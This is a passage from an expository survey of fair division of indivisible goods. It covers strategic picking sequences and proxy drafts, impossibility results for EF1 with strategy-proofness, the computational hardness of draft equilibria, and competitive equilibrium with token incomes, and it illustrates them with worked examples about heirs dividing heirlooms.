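Brams and Kaplan proposed a way to remove the advantage of insincere picking while keeping alternating turns. As Kalinowski and colleagues describe it, each time an agent picks an item, she may offer to swap it for one the other agent has already taken. Once all the items are taken, the agents accept or reject the offers, starting with the most recent.

In the heirs' game, Alice gained by opening with the painting and leaving the clock for later. With swap offers, Bob can respond by taking the clock and offering it for the painting. Alice then takes the ring, and at the end she accepts the swap because the clock is worth 3 to her and the painting only 2. She finishes with the clock and the ring, and Bob with the painting, which is the same result as under sincere picking, so her insincere opening gains her nothing.

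Brams and Kaplan proved their result for strict alternation. Kalinowski and colleagues extended the proof to every picking sequence for two agents and showed that the sincere allocation is the subgame-perfect equilibrium allocation of the modified game. They left the case of three or more agents open.

They call the modified procedure strategy-proof, but the result is weaker than the usual meaning of that term, under which Bob would not need to know anything about Alice. His defence works only if he knows her preferences. He has to take a clock worth 1 to him and pass up a ring worth 2, trusting that she will want to swap. If she refuses, he is left with the clock.

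### Letting a computer pick strategically

Budish and Cantillon designed a *proxy draft* for large groups. Each student submits an honest ranking of courses, and once the lottery has set the order, a computer decides when she should pick each one. It starts with her favourite course and reserves the latest of her turns at which that course will still have a place. It then does the same for her second choice with the turns that remain, and so on. Her early turns therefore go to popular courses that would be full by her later turns.

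The times at which courses fill up depend on everyone's picks. The computer therefore starts with the times from an ordinary draft, works out every student's best picks and runs the draft again with those picks. It repeats this until the times stop changing. Budish and Cantillon report that the times sometimes don't settle, so they change them slightly and continue. With the Harvard data, they always found a solution.

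A student in a very large group has almost no effect on when courses fill up, so she can't do better than submit her true ranking. At Harvard the results would have fallen between those of the manipulated draft and an honest one. Judged by average rank, 60 percent of students could expect to do better in the proxy draft than in the actual one, and 39 percent worse. The proxy draft prevents the mistakes students make when they misjudge a course's popularity, but not the crowding that strategic picks cause. Three heirs using it would have no assurance that a true ranking is best, because each heir's picks change what the others can get.

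### Why EF1 and strategy-proofness conflict

The remedies that are strategy-proof in small groups as well as large ones give up EF1, except in cases like the heirs' ABB. Chernulich and Yenmez prove that this is unavoidable for drafts, even under a weak version of strategy-proofness, which requires only that no misreport gives an agent a bundle that is better item by item.

EF1 requires everyone to pick once per round, so an agent's first two turns are consecutive only if she picks last in the first round and first in the second. Only one agent can do this. If two agents receive more than one item each, others pick between the first two turns of at least one of them, and for some preferences she gains by leaving an item that no one else will take before her next turn.

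Chernulich and Yenmez show that replacing turns with another rule for converting rankings into allocations doesn't avoid the problem either. Their result applies to two agents who receive at least two items each, and to rules that allocate every item and are *neutral*, meaning that they ignore what the items are called. The case of four items shows why the problem remains.

Suppose first that Alice and Bob submit the same ranking. To guarantee EF1, the rule must give each of them two items and must not give either the best two. Suppose it gives Alice the best and third-best items. Because the rule is neutral, it must do so for every ranking they share. Now let Alice's true ranking be a, b, c, d and Bob's b, c, a, d. If Alice submitted Bob's ranking, she would get b and a, her two favourites. The rule must therefore also give her a and b when she is honest, or she would misreport. That leaves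 Bob with c and d. But Bob could submit Alice's ranking and get b and d, which he prefers.

If the rule instead gives Alice the best and worst items when the rankings agree, the same contradiction arises when Bob ranks the items b, c, d, a. If it gives Bob the best item, the same argument applies with Alice and Bob swapped.

A rule that isn't neutral can succeed with four items. Alice takes the item she prefers from a and b, Bob takes the one he prefers from c and d, and each gets what the other leaves. Each makes only one choice, between two items, so neither can gain by lying. The allocation is also EF1, because without the item Bob chose, his bundle contains only the one Alice rejected, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Chernulich and Yenmez cite a 2017 theorem by Amanatidis, Birmpas, Christodoulou and Markakis that with two agents and five or more items, no rule, neutral or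 not, is both EF1 and strategy-proof in the full sense.

*Booster drafts*, which Chernulich and Yenmez credit to Caspari, use the same idea on a larger scale. The agents divide several pools of items, such as each month's games, by serial dictatorship and reverse the order from one pool to the next. This preserves strategy-proofness but limits envy only within each pool. With three pairs of items, Alice may choose first in two of them and take both items that Bob wants most.

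For three or more agents, a neutral and strategy-proof rule that allocates every item can satisfy EF1 if some agents receive only one item. It is still unknown whether such a rule can satisfy EF1 if everyone receives at least two.

These theorems show that misreporting can benefit people with some preferences, but not how often it does or how much harm it causes. In the Harvard data, the harm from misreporting was smaller than the harm from serial dictatorship. This is good evidence for large groups whose members each want many items, but weaker evidence for a family, where the heirs may know one another's tastes exactly and each pick matters more. However, serial dictatorship also looks worse in a family, because a single draw of lots can give one heir everything the others most wanted.

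## How hard the equilibrium is to compute, 2013 to 2026

The Harvard students could gain by misreporting if they knew roughly which courses would fill up, but agents who want to play the subgame-perfect equilibrium have to find it first. With two agents and additive preferences, the backward run finds it in one step per item. With three or more agents, that method fails, and in 1979 Brams and Straffin knew of nothing better than "checking many branches of the game tree", as Kalinowski and colleagues quote them.

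The tree grows quickly, because m items can be picked in m! orders. The draft of six athletes has 720 possible orders. With 60 items there are about 8 × 10⁸¹, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Many of these branches lead to the same position, which saves some work. If preferences are additive, the items an agent already holds add a fixed amount to her total, so her best next pick depends only on which items are left. A program can therefore solve each possible set of remaining items once, starting with the smallest, and store the results. Six items have only 64 such sets, and 20 items have about a million, which a laptop can handle. But each further item doubles the number, and 60 items have more than 10¹⁸ sets, too many to solve this way.

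### What NP-hard and PSPACE-hard mean

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A method whose running time doubles with each added item is not polynomial.

Researchers show that a problem is hard by comparing it with problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" is true when exactly one of x and y is true. It is easy to check whether a given choice of values works, but it can be very hard to find one that does. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a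 fast method for every problem in NP.

The class PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try one proposed solution after another and reuse the same memory. A problem is *PSPACE-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in PSPACE. Most researchers believe such problems are harder than those in NP.

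The standard PSPACE-hard problem is to decide whether a *quantified formula* is true. An example is "there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, the formula is true". One can think of this as a game in which one player sets x and an opponent then sets y. With the formula above, the opponent wins by giving y the same value as x, so the quantified formula is false even though the original formula is satisfiable. If the opponent had to set y first, the other player could win by giving x the opposite value.

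The claim that a player can win a game has the same form: there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on. If the moves can imitate the setting of variables, deciding who can win is PSPACE-hard. Many board games are hard for this reason. A recent example is Fjords, in which players lay out a landscape of hexagonal tiles and then expand across it. Davies (2026) proved in *Fjords is hard on honeycomb trees* that, if the supply of tiles and pieces is unlimited, deciding who can win the expansion phase is PSPACE-complete, meaning both PSPACE-hard and in PSPACE.

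Most such games are no harder than PSPACE because a computer can search the tree one path at a time, remembering only the current path and the best result so far at each turn along it. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (2026) uses this argument for primaries held in several stages. Deciding whether such a primary has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in non-random strategies is PSPACE-complete if the number of stages can grow, but is in a lower complexity class for any fixed number of stages.

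*The Complexity of Deciding Characteristic Formulae Modulo Nested Simulation* (2025) gives general conditions under which deciding who wins a two-player game is in PSPACE. The players must have opposed interests and see everything, the number of rounds must be polynomial, and each move must be easy to compute. An *alternating machine*, an idealised computer that can handle "there is" and "for every" steps directly, can then decide the winner in polynomial time, and the problems that such machines solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE.

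### A draft that evaluates a formula

In 2013, Kalinowski and colleagues proved that finding a subgame-perfect equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if the number of agents can grow with the number of items. They showed how to turn any quantified formula into a draft in which the agent for the first variable reaches a certain total exactly when the formula is true. A fast method for solving drafts would therefore also give a fast method for deciding whether quantified formulas are true.

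Each variable has an agent, who picks twice, and two items, which stand for true and false. On her first turn, the agent sets the variable by taking one of these items. She cannot wait until her second turn, because other agents would have taken both items by then. The agents for "there is" variables get a better second item if the formula comes out true, and the agents for "for every" variables get a better one if it comes out false.

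The formula is a list of *clauses*, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", all of which must be true. Another agent has to check each clause, but she can check an item only by trying to take it, and then it is gone. Each clause therefore needs its own copy of every variable's value.

Small groups of agents make the copies. Suppose item a stands for one of a variable's two values, and three agents, Dora, Emil and Fay, pick in the order Dora, Emil, Fay, Dora. Dora ranks b first, then c, then d. Emil ranks c first, then f. Fay ranks a first, then b, then a spare item.

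| Has the variable's agent taken a? | Dora | Emil | Fay | Dora | Item left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | c | f | a | b | d |
| Yes | b | c | spare | d | f |

If a is still there, Fay will take it, so Dora can leave b for later and start with c. If a is gone, Fay will want b, so Dora has to take b at once. The item left at the end, d or f, shows what the variable's agent did. Alice used the same kind of manoeuvre when she left the clock until later in the heirs' game. Larger groups work the same way and produce one copy for every clause.

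Each agent who checks a clause has one turn. She ranks highest the three leftovers that would show that part of her clause is true, followed by an item g, which is the same for all the clause agents. She takes one of the three leftovers if any is available, and otherwise takes g if it is still there. So g remains at the end only if every clause is true.

A final copying group turns the presence or absence of g into one reward item for each variable's agent. All agents have evenly spaced values, so an agent loses one point if her first pick is the second item in her ranking instead of the top one. To make the reward outweigh this loss, Kalinowski and colleagues place another item between the two possible rewards in her ranking and have an agent with only one turn take it at the start. The better reward is then worth two points more than the worse one. With m items, worth m − 1 down to 0, the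 first variable's agent gets at least (m − 2) + (m − 3) = 2m − 5 if the quantified formula is true and at most (m − 1) + (m − 5) = 2m − 6 if it is false.

A formula with four variables and five clauses becomes a draft with 70 agents and 143 items, plus extra agents who take the leftover items. None of the 70 picks more than twice, so the difficulty comes from the number of agents reacting to one another rather than from long-term planning by any one of them. Kalinowski and colleagues had already noted in the 2012 version that backward induction needs only polynomial memory. Together with the hardness proof, this makes the problem PSPACE-complete. The proof uses a specially designed order of turns, but Goldberg and colleagues observe that it is easy to adapt to round-robin.

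Walsh suggested in 2016 that this hardness might be useful, because agents who cannot work out how to manipulate a procedure may be sincere instead. The 2013 proof supports this only weakly, because it shows that some drafts are hard but leaves open whether ordinary ones are. Agents also don't need an exact equilibrium to gain from misreporting. The Harvard students, for example, did well with a simple rule about popular courses.

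### When agents agree about most items

If all agents agree on the value of every item, sincere picking is an equilibrium. Kalinowski and colleagues tried to extend this to cases where the agents disagree about only a few items. They call an item *single-valued* if all agents value it equally and *multi-valued* otherwise.

Their method searches the game tree but at each turn considers only the multi-valued items and the best single-valued item left. The idea is that nobody should pass over the best single-valued item for a worse single-valued one, since everyone agrees which is better. The number of courses of play then depends mainly on how many items are multi-valued, as the table shows for 20 items in total.

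| Multi-valued items | Courses of play to search |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 380 |
| 3 | 6,840 |
| 5 | 1,860,480 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Kalinowski and colleagues give a running time of order k! × mᵏ⁺¹ for k multi-valued and m single-valued items. This is polynomial if k is fixed, whatever the number of agents.

With three agents, however, the method can miss the equilibrium, even if they disagree about the value of only one item. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all value a clock at 5, a lamp at 3 and a vase at 2. A ring is worth 10 to Alice, 4 to Bob and 1 to Carol. The order is ABCA. Bob and Carol each pick only once, so they take their favourite remaining item.

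| Alice opens with | Bob takes | Carol takes | Alice's last item | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clock | ring | lamp | vase | 7 |
| lamp | clock | vase | ring | 13 |
| vase | clock | lamp | ring | 12 |
| ring | clock | lamp | vase | 12 |

The method compares only the clock and the ring as openings and chooses the ring, but Alice does better by opening with the lamp. Bob then takes the clock instead of the ring, and Carol prefers the vase to the ring. The published proof assumes that if Alice took the clock instead of the lamp, Bob would take the lamp instead of the clock, but he might take the ring.

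Walsh repeats the running time in the 2016 survey and in *Fair Division* (2020). The running time is correct for the search itself, but the search doesn't always find an equilibrium. The problem may still be easy for three or more agents when there are few multi-valued items, but proving this would take a different argument.

### Two agents, one of them submodular

The 2016 survey also listed the case of two agents with non-additive preferences as an open challenge. In September 2026, Goldberg and colleagues proved that this case is PSPACE-hard under ordinary round-robin, even if one agent's preferences are additive and the other's are submodular. The 2013 proof needed a new agent for every variable, but in the new proof the two agents set all the variables.

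Each variable xᵢ has three items, 0ᵢ, 1ᵢ and gᵢ. Two more items, φ and ¬φ, come at the end. Alice wants the formula to be true and Bob wants it to be false. With two variables, Alice and Bob value the items as follows.

| | 0₁ | 1₁ | g₁ | 0₂ | 1₂ | g₂ | φ | ¬φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 32 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 17/16 or 15/16 | 1 |
| Bob | 32 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

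The values fall so steeply that in equilibrium the agents finish each group of three before they start the next. Alice has the first and third turns. She takes 0₁ or 1₁, Bob has to take the other, and she gets g₁. The next three turns are Bob's, Alice's and Bob's, so Bob chooses between 0₂ and 1₂ and leaves the other for Alice. Because each group has an odd number of items, the first choice alternates between them.

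Alice's bundle now contains either 0ᵢ or 1ᵢ for each variable xᵢ, which gives the variable's value. She chose the value of x₁, and Bob chose the value of x₂ by choosing which item to leave her. Because 0ᵢ and 1ᵢ are worth the same, both agents can choose between them with only the last two items in mind.

Alice picks first from φ and ¬φ. To her, φ is worth 17/16 if her bundle makes the formula true and 15/16 if it doesn't, while ¬φ is always worth 1. So she takes φ only if the formula is true. Bob gets the other item. He prefers φ, so he tries to make the formula false.

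Suppose the formula is true when exactly one of the two variables is true. If Alice takes 1₁, Bob takes 0₂ and leaves her 1₂, so both variables are true and the formula is false. She then takes ¬φ and finishes with 32 + 16 + 8 + 1 = 57, while Bob gets 46. If the formula were "x₁ or x₂", Alice could make it true by taking 1₁, whatever Bob did next. She would then take φ and finish with 57 1/16, leaving Bob with 45. Determining whether Alice can get the extra 1/16 of a point therefore requires determining whether the quantified formula is true. The same reasoning applies with n variables, where the values of φ are 1 + 1/(8n) and 1 − 1/(8n).

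Goldberg and colleagues still had to make Alice's preferences submodular, so φ could not become more valuable to her as her bundle grew. They gave φ one of two values, depending on the formula, only when she holds exactly as many other items, not counting ¬φ, as she will have at that point in equilibrium. With fewer items, φ always has the higher of the two values, and with more items it is worth less than both.

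Alice's preferences in this construction are very artificial, because her value for one item contains the entire formula. The proof can use them because the input can describe an agent's preferences by any *Boolean circuit*, in effect a short program that computes the value of a bundle. The proof rules out a fast method that works for all submodular preferences, unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved quickly, but a fast method might still exist for more natural kinds.

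### Teams with positions to fill

Goldberg and colleagues therefore also studied *OXS preferences*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962 as assignment valuations. In their sports version, a team has several positions, and each player has a separate value in each position. The value of a bundle of players is the largest total the coach can get by assigning at most one player to each position.

Suppose one player is worth 10 in goal and nothing in attack, and another is worth 8 in goal and 3 in attack. Together they are worth 13, with the first in goal and the second in attack, although separately they are worth 10 and 8. Additive preferences are the special case in which every player has his own position. All OXS preferences are submodular, but a simple table of players and positions describes them completely, so an arbitrary formula cannot be encoded in them.

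With 11 such agents, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard. The proof reduces ordinary satisfiability to this problem. One agent, Alice, tries to make every clause true, and each appearance of a variable or its negation in the formula has its own item. For each clause in turn, she takes one of that clause's items, which commits her to making that part of the clause true. If she makes x₁ true for one clause, she must not rely on "not x₁" in another.

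Nine agents, in three groups of three, enforce this. After Alice chooses an item for a clause, they take the clause's other items and any later items that contradict her choice. If the formula is satisfiable, she can get one item from every clause. Otherwise, she eventually reaches a clause with no items left and ends up with a lower total. The 11th agent delays Alice by taking other items she wants, which gives the groups time for a second turn before she reaches the next clause.

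The positions let these agents react to Alice. In one of the building blocks, or *gadgets*, Alice may have taken item a, and items b and c contradict a. The three agents in a group all rank a first, then two filler items u and v, then b and c.

- If a is still there, the first agent takes a, the second u and the third v. Each has now filled the only position in which b or c would be useful, so they leave both.
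- If Alice has taken a, the first agent takes u, the second v and the third b. The first agent can't use u in the position that a would have filled, so she takes c for it on her next turn.

So the group removes b and c exactly when Alice has taken a. Other gadgets handle the second and third appearances of a variable. Goldberg and colleagues distribute the items so that no group handles two appearances of the same variable or two items of the same clause, because gadgets that shared items could interfere.

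In this construction only Alice makes real choices, and the other agents' responses are forced. That is enough to encode satisfiability, but encoding a quantified formula would require an opponent who also chooses values. The result is therefore a lower bound on the difficulty, and the problem with 11 OXS agents could be PSPACE-hard as well. The proof does not cover OXS preferences with fewer than 11 agents.

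### A fixed number of additive agents

None of these results covers three heirs with additive preferences. The linear-time method works only for two agents, the 2013 proof needs a number of agents that grows with the formula, and the 2026 proofs need preferences that are not additive. Goldberg and colleagues confirm that, as of September 2026, it was unknown whether the problem is hard or has a fast method for any fixed number of agents, three or more, with additive preferences. No later result appears to have settled the question by the end of November 2026.

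Walsh had posed this as a challenge in 2016 and in 2020 called it "stubbornly open". By then, a fast method existed for finding one agent's best response when the other agents' rankings were fixed and the number of agents was constant. But in an equilibrium, every agent's strategy must be a best response to the others', and the method doesn't find such a combination.

The new constructions are hard to adapt to additive agents because they rely on agents whose later picks depend on what they already hold. In the OXS proof, an agent who has filled a position leaves an item she would otherwise take. In the two-agent proof, Alice's last pick depends on her whole bundle. An additive agent's best pick depends only on the items left, so a hardness proof would have to use the remaining items to encode every earlier choice. The three-agent example with exponentially many equilibria doesn't encode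 earlier choices this way, because Alice's choice of opening in one set of six items has no effect on play in the next.

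## Competitive equilibrium for items that cannot be split, 2011 to 2017

Agents who take turns have to predict one another's picks. In a market, an agent only has to find the best bundle she can afford, which is easier. Heirs can imitate a market with token money. Each item has a price, and each heir receives an *income* in tokens, which represents her entitlement and is worthless after the division.

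A *competitive equilibrium* consists of prices and an allocation of all the items in which every agent holds the best bundle her income can buy. Let tᵢ be agent i's income, Xᵢ her bundle and p(X) the total price of the items in a bundle X. Two conditions must hold for every agent:

1. p(Xᵢ) ≤ tᵢ, so she can pay for her bundle.
2. p(Y) > tᵢ for every bundle Y that she prefers to Xᵢ, so she can't afford anything better.

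Suppose Alice and Bob each have an income of 1, the clock and the ring cost 0.5 each, and the painting costs 1. Alice buys the clock and the ring, which are worth 4 to her, because the painting is worth only 2 to her. Bob buys the painting, which is worth 3 to him, and no bundle he can afford is worth more. Every item has exactly one buyer, so this is a competitive equilibrium. Sincere picking under ABA produces the same allocation.

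It matters that the tokens are worthless afterwards. Budish (2008), in the working-paper version of *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, criticised universities that let students bid for courses with points but treated unspent points as if they had value. Suppose Alice has 1,000 points and bids her true values of 700, 200, 50 and 50 for four courses. The prices are 900, 250, 100 and 75. Every price exceeds her bid, so she gets no course and keeps 1,000 useless points. In a competitive equilibrium with these prices, she would spend all her points on the first and third courses.

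### Why equal incomes are fair, and why they can fail

If all incomes are equal, a competitive equilibrium is envy-free. Bob's bundle costs no more than his income, so Alice could have bought it with hers. She didn't, so she likes her own at least as much.

The equilibrium is also Pareto-efficient if no agent is indifferent between two bundles, even if incomes are unequal. Suppose another allocation made someone better off and nobody worse off. Everyone whose bundle changed would prefer the new one, so it would cost more than her income and therefore more than her old bundle. The new bundles would then cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same items at the same prices.

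This argument can fail when an agent values two items equally. *Efficiency and Sequenceability in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Additive Preferences* (Bouveret and Lemaître, 2016) gives an example in which one agent pays 1 for an item although she values another item just as much and it costs only 0.5. The agent who holds the cheaper item prefers the expensive one, so a swap would help that agent without harming anyone. The problem disappears if agents must choose the cheapest of their equally good bundles.

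When incomes are equal, there is sometimes no equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an income of 1 and there is only one item. If it costs 1 or less, both want to buy it, because unspent money is worth nothing to them. If it costs more than 1, neither can afford it, so no price makes demand equal to the supply of one item.

### Slightly unequal incomes and small errors

Budish (2011), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, responded by relaxing both parts of the definition for the assignment of courses to students. Students receive slightly different incomes, which the school can draw at random between 1 and 1 + β, for an arbitrarily small β > 0. Unequal incomes settle who gets a single item, but with complicated preferences there may still be no equilibrium. Budish therefore also lets a course have slightly too many or too few students.

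Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2013) state the result precisely in *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium*. For each course j, let zⱼ be the number of students assigned to it minus its number of places, except that zⱼ is 0 if the course has a price of zero and empty places. The *clearing error* is √(z₁² + z₂² + …). If there are M courses and each student takes at most k, then for any student preferences there are prices and incomes for which the clearing error is at most √(kM/2).

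This bound doesn't grow with the number of students. At Harvard Business School, where students took five courses per semester from about 50, the bound is about 11. That allows an error of 11 places in one course, or three places in each of 13 courses, out of about 4,500 places. The school could correct such errors by adding or removing a few chairs.

A family can't add a second clock. The theorem also guarantees nothing for three heirlooms if one heir may receive all of them, because its error bound is then √4.5 ≈ 2.1, more than the √3 ≈ 1.7 error from leaving every heirloom unallocated.

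Small income gaps preserve EF1. Suppose Bob holds k items and Alice, whose income is a, would still envy him whichever one he lost. Each of the k bundles that leave out one of his items must cost more than a, or she would have bought it. Each item appears in k − 1 of these bundles, so adding their prices gives (k − 1) × p(Bob's bundle) > k × a. Bob's income must therefore be more than k/(k − 1) times Alice's. If they hold five courses each, he needs over 25 percent more income than she has.

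Budish also tested the mechanism on the Harvard data. Students did better under it than in the draft with the rankings they actually submitted, but a bit worse than they would have done in the draft if everyone had ranked honestly. As with the proxy draft, no student in a very large school has a reason to misreport.

The existence proof does not show how to find the prices. Othman and colleagues proved that finding them is *PPAD-complete*, which makes it as hard as several other problems that always have a solution but no known fast method for finding it. In practice, a computer raises the prices of oversubscribed courses, lowers those of undersubscribed ones and repeats. In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) improved this search by also adjusting the incomes slightly. On one real course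 problem, their program found an equilibrium with no clearing error in under a minute, while the previous commercial program had not converged after four hours.

The faster program also let them search for ways students could gain by misreporting their preferences. They found few or none at two of three schools but a simple one at the third, and then added a constraint that made such misreports much harder to find. According to *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024), several business schools have replaced course bidding with Budish's mechanism.

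### Lotteries instead of errors

Later work has used chance more directly. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, give agents random incomes and look for a single set of prices at which demand equals supply on average. Suppose Alice's and Bob's incomes are each equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.1. If the only item costs 1.05, each can afford it half the time, so average demand is one. The organiser then links the two draws so that exactly one of Alice and Bob can afford it. With larger bundles, the final allocation may still exceed or fall short of supply, but the possible error for each item does not grow with the size of the market.

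Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment*, avoid such errors by choosing a lottery over complete allocations. In their example of what can otherwise go wrong, two students are assigned to two rooms, A and B, for four years. One student is promised an equal chance of A or B for all four years, and the other an equal chance of ABAB or BABA. On average, each room has one occupant every year, but no lottery over complete allocations can give both students what they were promised.

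They proved that there is always a lottery over feasible allocations that is efficient and envy-free before the draw. It can also be a *Lindahl equilibrium*, in which everyone buys the same lottery at her own prices. With one item and two heirs, a coin toss is such a lottery. After the toss, however, one heir has the item and the other has nothing, whereas EF1 limits the envy that remains after the draw.

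### Equilibrium for almost all incomes

Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen (2017), in *Competitive Equilibria with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets*, kept the requirement that every item go to exactly one agent, and asked how often an equilibrium fails to exist. With one item and two agents, there is no equilibrium only if the incomes are equal. If the incomes are 1.0001 and 1, any price between them gives an equilibrium.

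They say that an equilibrium exists for *almost all incomes* if, for any preferences, the combinations of incomes without an equilibrium have measure zero. With two agents, for example, the combinations with equal incomes have measure zero because they form a line in the plane. A tiny random change to the incomes then avoids the exceptions with probability 1. Unlike Budish, they allow incomes that are far apart, so the result also covers parties with unequal claims.

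For monotone preferences, they proved that an equilibrium exists for almost all incomes if there are at most three items, with any number of agents, or four items and two agents. In the easy case of two items, the richest agent spends her whole income on her favourite, and the second richest spends hers on the other item. This is an equilibrium because the second can't afford the first one's item, the first can't afford both, and nobody else can afford either. For three and four items, they worked through the possible ratios between the incomes. They left open the cases of four items with three or four agents, which Segal-Halevi later settled by attaching prices to a picking sequence.

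*Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) shows that, with only two agents and five items, a competitive equilibrium can fail to exist for a whole range of incomes. The items could be two shoes, a hat, a scarf and a coat. Alice needs both shoes because she wants to wear them, while Bob wants only one to display.

| | Left shoe | Right shoe | Both shoes | Hat | Scarf | Coat |
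|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 20 | 700 | 201 | 202 | 203 |
| Bob | 500 | 501 | 502 | 201 | 202 | 203 |

The values of the clothes add to each other and to the value of any shoes. Suppose Alice's income is larger than Bob's, but by less than a third. We can assume that both spend everything, because raising the price of an item until its owner has no money left preserves an equilibrium. In this case, no split of the items gives a competitive equilibrium.

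| Split | Why it is not an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Bob has both shoes | Alice can afford his bundle, and the shoes are worth more to her than all the clothes (700 against 606) |
| Alice has both shoes | The cheaper shoe costs less than two thirds of Bob's income, so he would give up his two most expensive items for it |
| One shoe each, all the clothes to Alice | Both would gain if Alice had the shoes and Bob had the clothes |
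| One shoe each, at most one piece of clothing to Alice | She prefers Bob's bundle and can afford it |
| One shoe each, two pieces of clothing to Alice | Bob's bundle would have to cost more than hers |

In the last case, Alice would exchange her shoe for Bob's piece of clothing, so the clothing must cost more than her shoe. She would also exchange her two pieces of clothing for his shoe, so his shoe must cost more than both together. Bob's bundle would therefore cost more than Alice's, although he has less money.

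Assuming submodular preferences does little to rule out such examples. An equilibrium depends only on how agents rank bundles, and Babaioff and colleagues showed that submodular values can represent every strict monotone ranking. One way is to list the bundles from worst to best and give them the values 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Adding an item to a bundle then raises its value by at least half of the distance to 1. Any larger bundle containing the first one is higher on the list, so its value can rise by at most that much. Even Alice's wish for a pair of shoes can be represented this way, by keeping her ranking and changing the numbers.

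Additive preferences are more restrictive. Babaioff and colleagues proved that with two additive agents, every Pareto-efficient allocation is an equilibrium for some incomes. If both agents receive something, one can set each item's price to the sum of their values for it and give each agent just enough income to buy the bundle they receive. Suppose Alice could gain by exchanging some of her items, S, for some of Bob's, T, at no extra cost. Alice would value T more than S, but the two agents' combined value for T would be no higher than for S, so Bob would value T less than S. Both would gain from the exchange, so the allocation would not be Pareto-efficient.

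That argument relies on choosing incomes to suit the allocation. The problem is harder when the incomes are fixed in advance. For two agents with additive preferences, Babaioff and colleagues showed that an equilibrium exists if the incomes are different but nearly equal, or if some allocation gives each agent at least as large a share of the total value as her share of the total income. If the agents have identical preferences, an equilibrium exists for almost all incomes. In 2017 they left open whether this holds for all additive preferences.

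### What an income guarantees

Envy-freeness is too strict a standard when claims are unequal, so Babaioff and colleagues extended the maximin share instead. Alice's *l-out-of-d maximin bundle* is the best bundle she can guarantee herself if she divides a set of items into d parts, an opponent removes d − l parts and she keeps the other l. If she puts each of the three heirlooms in its own part and the opponent takes one, the worst pair she can be left with is the painting and the ring. This pair is her 2-out-of-3 maximin bundle, and it is worth 3 to her.

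Segal-Halevi proved a guarantee that applies to any group K of agents. If Alice's income is at least l/d of the group's total income, her equilibrium bundle is at least as good for her as the l-out-of-d maximin bundle of everything the group holds. In symbols, where A is Alice's bundle, t_A is her income and ≽ means "at least as good for Alice as",

t_A ≥ (l/d) × Σ_{i∈K} tᵢ implies A ≽ the l-out-of-d maximin bundle of ⋃_{i∈K} Xᵢ.

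To prove this, let P be the total price of the group's items. Every member can pay for her own bundle, so P is at most the group's total income, and Alice's income is at least (l/d) × P. If Alice divides the group's items into d parts, the l cheapest together cost at most (l/d) × P. She can afford them, so her bundle must be at least as good. An opponent who wants to harm her can leave her l parts that are no better than these, so her bundle is at least as good as whatever the opponent leaves her, however she divides the items.

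Suppose Alice has an income of 2 and Bob has 1. Alice has two thirds of their combined income, so every equilibrium gives her at least her 2-out-of-3 maximin bundle, worth 3. Bob has one third, so he is guaranteed only the worst of three parts. If each part is one heirloom, the worst part is the clock, worth 1 to him.

Several familiar guarantees follow from particular choices of K, l and d:

- **Envy-freeness.** Let the group be Bob alone and set l = d = 1. If Alice's income is at least as large as Bob's, she likes her bundle at least as much as his. With equal incomes, this holds for every pair of agents.
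- **The maximin share.** Let the group be all n agents and set l = 1 and d = n. With equal incomes, Alice has 1/n of the total, so she gets at least her maximin share.
- **Budish's approximation.** With the same group, set d = n + 1. If incomes are nearly equal, everyone has at least 1/(n + 1) of the total and gets at least the maximin share she would have if there were one more agent.

Babaioff and colleagues had proved the guarantee for the group of all agents, which yields the maximin share but not envy-freeness. Their version can still be stronger than Budish's approximation. Suppose two agents with nearly equal incomes share five items of about the same value. Budish's approximation divides the items into three parts and so guarantees each agent only one item, but their version guarantees each agent two, because each has more than two fifths of the income.

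If Alice's income is much larger than Bob's, the absence of envy is a weak guarantee for her. Segal-Halevi found that an equilibrium guarantees her more if she has at least twice his income and additive preferences. However she splits her bundle in two, one part is worth at least as much to her as his whole bundle. Otherwise she would do better to keep the cheaper part and buy Bob's bundle with the rest of her money. So if she values three items at 4, 6 and 7, an equilibrium can't give her the first two and Bob the third, even though she values her bundle more than his.

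Even a small income gap can matter to the heirs. Suppose Alice has 1.1 and Bob has 1, and the clock costs 0.05, the painting 1.05 and the ring 1. Alice buys the clock and the painting, worth 5 to her, and Bob buys the ring, worth 2 to him. Strategic picking under ABA produces the same allocation. With equal incomes, Bob would have been sure of 3. But the earlier prices, at which he gets the painting, still give an equilibrium, so the incomes alone don't determine how well he does.

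### Allocations that sincere picking can reach

Both equilibria give the heirs an allocation that some way of taking turns also produces. Bouveret and Lemaître studied this connection for additive preferences and sincere picking, asking which allocations can result from at least one order of turns.

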